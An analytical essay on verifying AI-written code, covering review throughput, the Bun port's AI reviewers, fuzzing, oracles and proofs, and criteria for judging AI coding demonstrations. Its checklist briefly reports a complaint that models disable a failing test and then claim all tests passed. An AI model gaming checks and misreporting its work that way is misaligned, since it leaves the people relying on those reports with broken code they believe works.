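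The figure of 400 lines an hour comes from a study that ended in May 2006, in which 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to a teleconferencing system for ten months. Reviewers who read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour found fewer defects per line, and AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* concludes that anyone going faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code. The company that made the review software did the analysis and wrote the article, which leaves out the statistical methods. Some reviewers may also have read quickly because the code was simple and had few defects.

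*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) allowed for differences in developers' ability and recommended reviewing 200 lines an hour or less. Even at that rate, code reviews found only somewhat more than half of the defects. Reading Bun's new lines at 200 an hour would take about 5,000 hours. The study's data came from developers reviewing their own code, so reading someone else's might take longer. A close translation may be quicker to check because a reviewer can compare each function with the original, but the reviewer would then also have to read half a million lines of Zig.

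Sumner estimated that a port by hand would take three engineers a year, or roughly 6,000 hours. Reading every line once would have taken between 42% and 84% as long. The agents would still have saved time, but much less than if only the 11 days are counted. At an assumed $100 an hour, even the faster reading would have cost $250,000, compared with about $165,000 for the tokens.

Sumner writes that he read a lot of the new code next to the Zig original and otherwise checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies and enforcing the porting guide. He didn't try to read everything. At 400 lines an hour, he would have covered only about 5% of the new code by reading 12 hours a day for all 11 days.

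### A company that doubled its pull requests

Many companies now produce ordinary code changes faster than before. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

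Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests a month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. He et al. compared developers' output before and after they started using AI with the output, over the same months, of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also set no limit on spending per developer, which makes it a favourable case.

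Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
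| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, people still commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new one. These figures are rough because the shares and totals may not start from the same month.

He and colleagues looked for damage and found little. Reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to send a bug fix to the same repository within two weeks than to send a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence against gradual damage, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting it. A payroll fault that affects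 only annual bonuses, for example, can go unnoticed until December. Reverts also don't measure readability, and poor readability was a common reason for maintainers to reject patches that passed their tests.

Money doesn't seem to have been the main limit on human review. In April 2026 the company spent $856 on Claude Code for each developer who wrote pull requests, or about $19 per pull request. Reading 61 lines at 400 lines an hour takes nine minutes, which costs about $15 if a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour. Understanding how a change affects the rest of the program takes longer, but a company could afford that for most changes. However, it can't add reviewers who know its code as quickly as it can buy tokens.

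AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same author in the same month. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that open-source projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. The agents may have received smaller or better-defined tasks, or some projects may have checked less. Most pull requests that people wrote with AI in the sample of *On Autopilot?* (2026) closed without an explicit review.

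*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for much of it. The review rate for contributors the paper calls fleet operators fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't be the whole reason that others seldom review their work.

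### Slower in 2025, probably faster in 2026

He and colleagues counted finished changes, which doesn't show how long a developer spends checking AI output on a single task. METR measured this in early 2025, with models that are now old, in a randomised trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

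The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

Checking the AI's code was part of the reason. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three quarters of them said they read every line it wrote. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of the work at intervals of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks done with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output.

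That checking explains only part of the slowdown. If a task took 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 with it. Checking took 9% of the 119 minutes, or about 11 minutes, so the task would still have taken 108 minutes without it. Developers also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and trying approaches they later abandoned. But the 9% may understate the time spent checking, because the recordings counted testing and debugging separately, and some of that time must have gone to code the AI had written.

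METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

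METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 by hand. The trial therefore tended to miss the cases where AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

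The second trial gives no new figure for time spent checking, and one would now be harder to get. Some developers run several agents at once and review one agent's work while another is still writing, so they can't easily say how long a single task took. Their overall impressions aren't a good substitute. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the developers in the first trial were also confident that AI had saved them time.

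### What can replace a human reader

If nobody can read all the code, a company needs other ways to find mistakes in it. The Bun port relied first on its existing tests, which catch any fault that changes a result they check but miss faults in behaviour nobody thought to test. The tests covered less on Windows, with 1.01 million checks against 1.39 million on Linux. A platform that passed every test in one run sometimes failed in a later one, so Sumner couldn't treat a single passing run as final.

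He also had AI agents review every change. For each task, one agent wrote the code. At least two others, also Claude, saw the change but none of the first agent's notes or reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong and find out why. Another agent applied their corrections before the code went into the repository. During the translation itself, reviewers also compared each new file with the Zig original and the porting guide. Agents repeated the same cycle for compiler errors and failing tests. Sumner separated the roles because he thinks an agent, much like a human author, is biased towards getting its own code accepted.

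The reviewers caught bugs that the Rust compiler had let through. In one case, an agent's code called a C library to close a pipe, a channel for passing data between programs. The library keeps using the pipe's memory for a moment and then frees it. But Rust's automatic clean-up would have freed that memory immediately, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled because Rust's compiler doesn't check what a C library does. The corrected code lets the library free the memory.

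Sumner shows three such catches and says there were many more, but he doesn't say how many or how often the reviewers objected to correct code. Without those numbers, readers can't calculate what share of the bugs the reviewers found.

*Fuzzing* automates almost all of the search for bugs. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and reports any that make it crash or misuse memory. A coverage-guided fuzzer also keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and varies them to make more. After the merge, Sumner's team started fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, which work out the structure of text. By July the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests. Claude writes these fixes and people review them, so the reviewers read about 15 changes instead of all the parser code.

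Fuzzing misses wrong answers that don't crash the program. A fuzzer could find that a payroll system crashes when someone enters 30 February, but it wouldn't detect an incorrect salary.

An oracle can fill that gap. In one of Bun's regressions, the Rust version crashed on text stored in two-byte units if the text had an odd number of bytes, while the old version ignored the last byte. Running both versions on such a text would have shown the difference. Other differences are harder to trigger. The port accidentally cut the number of long file names that Bun can store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and a comparison on small projects would have missed the change.

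An oracle can also be wrong. Sumner lists 128 bugs that the new Bun fixes and the old one still has, so someone has to decide which version is right when they disagree. The two versions may also agree because they share a mistake. The port copied an error in the file-name code from the Zig version, where the higher limit had prevented it from being triggered.

The strongest guarantee comes from a *machine-checked proof*. A programmer or an agent states in a formal language what the code must do and writes an argument that it does so for every possible input. A separate program then checks each step of the argument. For the date-sorting function, the statement would need three parts:

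- the output is in date order;
- it contains exactly the same entries as the input;
- entries with equal dates stay in the order they arrived.

The second part excludes a function that always returns an empty list, and the third excludes the function that sometimes pays people the wrong salary.

Proofs suit AI-written code because the program that checks them rejects a faulty argument however convincing it sounds. A person only has to read the statement being proved, not the code or the proof, and make sure that the agent hasn't weakened it. This takes a few minutes for a sorting function, but the statement for a bonus scheme would have to contain all the rules that the payroll office hasn't yet settled. A proof also covers only what the statement describes, so it wouldn't reveal that someone had loaded last year's tax table.

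Rust's compiler offers a limited version of this. Outside unsafe blocks, it rules out certain memory faults for every input, so a reviewer checking for those faults can concentrate on the roughly 27,000 lines of Bun's Rust code that were inside unsafe blocks in July. At 400 lines an hour, that takes about 68 hours, compared with 1,950 for all of Bun's Rust code. The real figure would be higher, because whether an unsafe line is correct often depends on the code around it, but one person could still finish the job in a few weeks.

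### The call that disappeared

One of the port's 19 known regressions got past the compiler, the test suite and the AI reviewers. The faulty line looks almost the same in both languages. It involves an *assertion*, which checks something the programmer believes must be true and stops the program if it isn't.

Bun includes a server that web developers use while they are working on a site. When a developer edits a file, the server updates the page in the browser without reloading it. To do this, it keeps a record of the site's files and how they relate to each other. In the Zig version, one line added a file to this record and asserted that the file had ended up in the expected position. In simplified form, the line was

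assert(add_file(f) == expected_position)

Zig's assert is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument before calling it. That evaluation adds the file in every build of the program.

The agents translated assert as Rust's debug_assert!. Programmers usually compile a program in two ways, as a *debug build* with extra checks for their own use and as a faster *release build* for users. Rust removes a debug_assert! from the release build, including everything in the brackets, so the released version of Bun never added the file. Live updating worked in debug builds, but in the released version it failed with an error message on some sites that used React, a popular library for building web pages.

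A payroll system could have the same fault if one line both saved a clerk's correction and asserted that the save had succeeded. The system would save the correction during a programmer's tests but never in the payroll office.

A test could have caught the regression only if it ran on a release build and covered that kind of site. A parser fuzzer would not have targeted it. Comparing the old and new servers would have exposed it only if somebody had tried the right kind of edit. A person reading the two versions side by side might well have approved the line, because it looks like a faithful translation. To catch the mistake, they would have to remember how each language treats assertions and notice that this one has a side effect.

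The repair is simply to add the file on one line and check the position on the next. Once someone understands the fault, a search for every `debug_assert!` that changes something would find any others like it.

### Can AI reviewers keep up?

Optimists about AI checking point out that it can grow with the amount of code. The port's 64 agents included its reviewers, and the $165,000 covered their work. If agents write ten times as much code next year, a company can run ten times as many AI reviewers, but it can't hire ten times as many experienced engineers. Models that get better at writing code should also get better at finding faults in it. The results of He and colleagues give this view some support, because the share of reverts didn't rise as AI reviews spread to 84% of pull requests.

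Sceptics reply that the reviewers are too similar to the author. If a model doesn't realise that Rust removes the contents of a debug_assert! from release builds, a second copy of the model may not realise it either, even when firmly told to assume that the code is wrong. A reviewer that starts without seeing the author's reasoning won't be influenced by it, but it still has the same training.

The size of the problem depends on how many faults the reviewers share a blind spot for. Suppose every reviewer overlooks a share b of all faults, and each independently misses a share m of the rest. Then n reviewers together miss

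b + (1 − b)mⁿ

If b is 10% and m is 11%, one reviewer misses about 20% of the faults. Two together miss about 11%, and adding more reviewers can't bring the share below 10%. Without a shared blind spot, five reviewers who each missed 20% would together miss about 0.03%.

Bun's regressions suggest that b is above zero. Sumner says most of them came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, as one would expect if authors and reviewers shared a weakness. But human engineers make the same mistake, so this doesn't show that human reviewers would have done better. Nineteen regressions in a million lines also isn't many, though that counts only those found by July.

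I think the optimists have the better case for ports and the sceptics for new software. Users of a port can often tell when something that used to work no longer does, and developers can compare the two versions to find out why. Each blind spot found this way can become a test or a rule for later reviews. With a new bonus scheme, there is no earlier version to check the agents' work against, so a misunderstanding shared by the author and reviewers could last for years.

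A company could measure the overlap by planting known faults in its code and counting how many get past every reviewer, first with copies of one model and then with models from different developers. Bun's 19 regressions would make a good starting set, since each got past at least two AI reviewers. The company would have to disguise them, because Sumner has published explanations of several, and newer models may have been trained on those explanations.

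## Criteria for judging a demonstration

Arguments about whether a result counts are easier to settle if people say beforehand what would convince them. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus did so in 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system as flexible and reliable as a person) by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against this and listed five things he predicted AI still wouldn't be able to do in 2029. One was to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert. Combining existing libraries wouldn't count. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five. Other people added to the stake, which reached $500,000 within a week, but Musk hadn't replied by then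 (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022).

Marcus used the same coding task again in December 2024, in a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. As of June 2026, they had not announced a ruling. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but that forecast is too old to reflect what current models can do.

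The result of the wager may be weak evidence of how well AI can code. Three of the other tasks are to write Pulitzer-level books, write Oscar-level screenplays and make Nobel-level discoveries. Brundage needs AI to complete eight of the ten tasks, so he loses if it fails at all three, even if it passes the coding test easily.

### What "bug-free" leaves open

Two strengths of Marcus's coding test are that it sets a minimum size and lets the request come from a non-expert. Most demonstrations avoid non-expert requests, which are still demanding. The models in SWE-Journey did far worse with a simulated non-coder than with a simulated software architect.

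The "bug-free" requirement is the weak part of the test. One bug is enough to fail, but, as Dijkstra pointed out, testing can never show that a program has none. The requirement is also extremely strict. If each line independently has a chance q of containing a bug, a 10,000-line program is bug-free with probability (1 − q)^10,000. For that probability to be at least 95%, the bug rate can't exceed about one per 195,000 lines. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten objected in 2022 that people can't consistently write 10,000 lines without a bug either. If so, failing the test doesn't distinguish an AI system from a good programmer.

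A user of Manifold, a prediction market, rewrote the test for this reason. The rules of *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* describe "bug-free" as silly and untestable, and instead require that the code have no more bugs than a person's version would. The AI may also use libraries as often as programmers normally do. In July 2025, traders put the chance of success at 80%.

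The new standard is better because people can meet it. But it requires someone to write a second program for comparison, and the market's creator alone decides whether many small bugs are worse than one serious one. Marcus and Brundage instead leave such decisions to a panel they both accept, which can consult experts and take months to decide.

"Reliably" also needs a numerical threshold. Marcus and Brundage later required success on 20 papers out of 20 for their mathematics task, but they set no threshold for the coding task. Twenty successes on 20 randomly chosen specifications would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 14%. A commenter on Marcus's blog asked whether the 10,000 lines have to be written in one go. This matters a great deal because an agent that can run and repair its code is much more likely to succeed than a model that has to get everything right the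 first time.

### A forecast that came true in 11 days

In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, published on 8 January 2026, Simon Willison predicted that within three years somebody would have built "a full web browser mostly using AI assistance", and that it wouldn't even be surprising. He chose a browser because sceptics often said that AI could handle only toy projects, and a browser was the most ambitious project he could think of that had a clear goal for agents.

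Eleven days later, Willison tried Cursor's browser and wrote that it was roughly the quality he had in mind. He was also very surprised, contrary to his forecast. On 27 January, after trying the browser that one engineer and one agent had built, he made a harder prediction, that a small team using AI would build a "production-grade" browser by 2029.

Neither "full" nor "production-grade" has a threshold. A browser that displays two websites legibly might be a full browser to one reader and a prototype to another. Willison expected conformance suites to make the project possible, so he could have defined success as, for instance, passing 90% of the tests in a named suite.

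"From scratch" is also open to interpretation. Willison thinks it reasonable that the one-agent browser leaves drawing text and images to the operating system, but a stricter reader could object that drawing text is a large part of what a browser does. The creator of the Manifold market asked whether Marcus's ban on gluing libraries together meant that the AI would have to write in assembly, the language closest to a processor's instructions. Every program relies on something its developers didn't write, so listing what a project relies on is more useful than calling it "from scratch".

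"Mostly AI" could refer to lines of code, hours of work or decisions. People who agree to count lines must also agree on whose lines to count. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examines a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI was writing 90% of the code within the company. When his interviewer asked about the claim, Amodei said it was true of many teams but not all. If half of a company's code came from teams at 90% and half from teams at 40%, the company's figure would be 65%. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) points out that people may also still approve code line by line when they write very little of it. That would be consistent with Willison's forecast, which puts no limit on what people contribute.

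He also forecast that in 2026 it would become "undeniable" that language models write good code. This is even harder to score, because it is unclear whether one programmer's denial, such as George Hotz's in May, counts against it.

### Eight questions to ask

Most of these disputes are about facts that the people who ran the project know and could publish. A reader can look for these facts by asking eight questions.

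1. Did anyone define success beforehand? A good answer is a dated statement of the task, the passing score, the help and number of attempts allowed, and who decides. Manifold's *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line codebase before 2026?* does most of this. It allows one final attempt and restricts human help to things like permission to install software. But if no suitable benchmark exists, the result depends on the consensus of online forums, which is a poor way to settle a dispute that started there.

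2. Who or what checked the result, and could the system see or alter the check? A good answer names the checker, says which parts were hidden from the system and explains how the testers looked for cheating. Hotz complains of models that disable a failing test and then report that all tests passed. The checker doesn't have to be a person reading code. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, recalls a chip company that normally didn't review code because it trusted its testing, and that shipped less than one significant user-visible bug a year. But its engineers were testing specialists, and Bau (2026), in *Hunting Zombies*, warns that testing a million lines is harder than it seems. "It passed the tests" is therefore incomplete without a description of what the tests cover.

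3. What existing code, tests or oracle did the system have? A good answer lists every library, test suite, document and reference program, and says whether the model had probably seen the original code in training. It is better still if the testers took one of these away and reported how much worse the system did.

4. What did people contribute? A good answer says who intervened, how often and why, and how well they knew the project. Fortune (2026) calls Jarred Sumner the best possible person to supervise the Bun port, since he created Bun, and advises extreme caution about using his success as a model for business.

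5. How many attempts failed? A good answer counts every run, including those that the developers abandoned while building the harness. For a benchmark, it also names the tasks that went badly. Clark (2026) relays that AI struggled most on MirrorCode with ruff, a program that checks and formats Python code, and also did poorly on a mathematics package and a program that authenticates email. That is useful to anyone planning a similar project.

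6. What did it cost, including checking? A good answer adds the price of the tokens to the hours people spent on preparation, supervision and review, and to the cost of repairs afterwards.

7. Can outsiders inspect and run it? A good answer provides the code, its history, the tests, instructions and a named version that works. For a benchmark, outsiders also need the tasks. Epoch AI has published MirrorCode's harness and 22 of its 25 programs, which make 132 tasks in six programming languages. It keeps the other three private, so outsiders can't repeat the whole benchmark, but those three are less likely to end up in training data.

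8. Has it survived changes and use? A good answer says who relies on the program, since when, what faults they have found and how hard it has been to change. For a program released last week, the honest answer is that nobody knows yet.

### The questions applied to four cases

The table applies these questions to the four best-known results.

| | C compiler | Cursor's browser | Bun port | gotree |
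|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success defined beforehand | compile Linux, without saying exactly what that meant | "from scratch", without saying which parts | pass Bun's existing tests | pass every test; missed by one |
| Check | visible test suites and GCC; outsiders later ran new tests | screenshots; outsiders later tried it on a few pages | visible tests, AI reviewers, partial reading by Sumner | automatic, with some tests hidden and the grader out of reach |
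| Existing material | test suites, GCC | web standards, Servo's parsers, Taffy | all the old code, its tests, the old version | the running program, its manual, example tests |
| People's contribution | tests and harness, adjusted during the work | harness; none during a run, according to Lin | planning and close supervision | task and tests; none during a run |
| Failed attempts | earlier models fell short | two earlier ways of organising the agents worked badly | one full port, after a trial on three files | several versions; number not reported in Epoch AI's summary |
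| Cost | just under $20,000, without Carlini's time | trillions of tokens | about $165,000, without Sumner's time or later repairs | $251, without preparing the tests |
| Open to outsiders | yes, though one failed to build Linux with it | yes, after a broken start | yes | benchmark harness and most tasks |
| Changes and use | 11 bugs fixed by an outsider; no known users | no known users | millions of devices; hundreds of issues fixed since | not reported |

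None of the four demonstrations has a complete cost figure. Three of the figures leave out the cost of people's time, and the browser's is given in trillions of tokens instead of money. That many tokens could cost very different amounts, because AI companies charge much less for text that a model rereads from storage than for text it writes. The $251 and $165,000 figures are also hard to compare directly, because Epoch AI had prepared gotree's tests in advance and nobody had to get the agent's version of gotree ready for users.

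Because the last row is "not reported", the result can't support a claim about how well agents' code holds up over time. This isn't a criticism of gotree, since Epoch AI was building a test and there is no need for a second version of gotree.

### Three views, three rankings

People who prefer controlled tests would rank gotree first. Its passing score was fixed and strict, some of the tests were hidden, and the same benchmark includes programs that the agents failed to rebuild. The compiler probably comes second, because Carlini had given earlier models the same task and outsiders later ran tests the agents had never seen. Some would rank the Bun port above the compiler because its standard was more precise, though it had no comparison between models. Cursor's browser comes last, since its developers never said what would count as success.

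People who want whole systems would rank the compiler first, because the agents had to make its stages work together and outsiders confirmed that the design was basically sound. The browser is perhaps second for its range of components, although the version built by one agent makes its size much less impressive. Gotree would be third because its 40 commands depend less on one another. The Bun port is by far the most valuable of the four, but it comes last on this view because the agents copied a design that people had already worked out.

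For people who count only software in use, the Bun port is first and the others don't qualify.

All three groups can accept every entry in the table and still disagree, because they care about different rows. The first group looks mainly at failed attempts and at how success was defined and checked, the second at what the agents had to work out for themselves, and the third at use. Which rows matter most depends on the claim. For a company that wants to port its payroll system, the Bun port is the closest comparison of the four, even though it is the least original. For a company that wants an entirely new kind of payroll system, the compiler is a better comparison than the Bun port, though still not a very close one.

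### Could it do this, and would you want it to?

Some of the questions are mainly about ability (whether the system could do the work at all), and others are mainly about usefulness (whether someone with a choice would have it done this way).

For a claim about ability, the check, the existing material and people's contribution are the important rows, and cost matters much less. Marcus and Brundage suggest allowing about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, and they would count a task as feasible even if nobody had a commercial reason to do it. The compiler, gotree and the Bun port all used far less than $1 million of computing. The Bun port was merged after 11 days, which also fits within ten person-weeks if Sumner did most of the supervision. But the stable release came 14 weeks after the merge, so one engineer working on it full-time until then would have exceeded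 the limit.

One real success is enough to show that a system can do a task, but failed attempts still matter if the grader is imperfect. Suppose a system can't do a task at all, and the grader wrongly accepts 2% of its attempts. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A single published success is therefore convincing only if the grader is very reliable or the number of attempts was small.

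A program's usefulness depends on the alternatives. GCC is free and better than Claude's compiler, and the original gotree is also free, so there is little reason to use either new program, though both are still evidence of ability. The Bun port was useful largely because the alternative was to keep the old code. Sumner says he would never have started a port by hand.

Hotz's criticism mixes the question of what coding agents can do with the question of whether companies should use them. According to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"*, he spent six months testing models and tools and found that they produce prototypes quickly but fail on the fine details. He adds that the faults are becoming harder to detect, and that large organisations are especially at risk because their weaker developers won't notice them. If he is right, many companies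 would do better to use agents less. But he also concludes that today's language models will never truly be able to code, which doesn't follow, because a tool can be very capable and still be a bad choice for people who can't check its work.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy agrees with part of the complaint. He describes agents' code as bloated, repetitive and brittle, and says "it works, but it's just really gross". But he thinks that people who use agents well can become far more than ten times as productive. These opinions are easy to reconcile if the programs are short-lived or someone cleans them up, and harder to reconcile for a payroll system that a company will keep changing for 20 years. His estimate is a personal impression, and he had just joined Anthropic when he gave it.

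### Changing the standard afterwards

It is reasonable to set a harder test once a system has passed the old one, as Willison did openly with his browser forecast. But pretending that the stricter standard was there all along is unfair, because then no result can ever count as progress.

Critics may also discover after a success that the test was faulty, for example because the agent had seen the answers, which is a good reason to throw out the result. Asking whether the critic would raise the same objection to a person's work helps to tell a real fault from an excuse. If a student working alone had written Claude's C compiler, few people would call it trivial just because better compilers exist, though they might still refuse to use it.

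Changes made before anyone claims success are less suspicious, particularly if they are dated. In June 2024, Marcus added a requirement to his 2022 bet that a single system do three of the five tasks. This made the test harder, but he labelled it as a later clarification, and it fits a bet about *general* intelligence. Manifold's market *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able to write a sophisticated 2000 line program?* became easier a year before its deadline, when its creator cut the required output from 2,000 lines to 500. The title still includes the old figure, so anyone who cites the result by title will overstate it.

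Supporters lower the standard in other ways too. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that recent claims to have reached AGI depend on redefining it as good performance on benchmarks. In coding, the change is usually less explicit. A project may set out to build a browser from scratch and produce one that uses existing parsers and displays some pages, after which people focus mostly on the number of agents and lines of code. Comparing the project with human work helps here too. The first published version of Cursor's browser had a million lines of code but didn't compile. If a contractor delivered that, the customer would ask for a version that compiled, regardless of its length.
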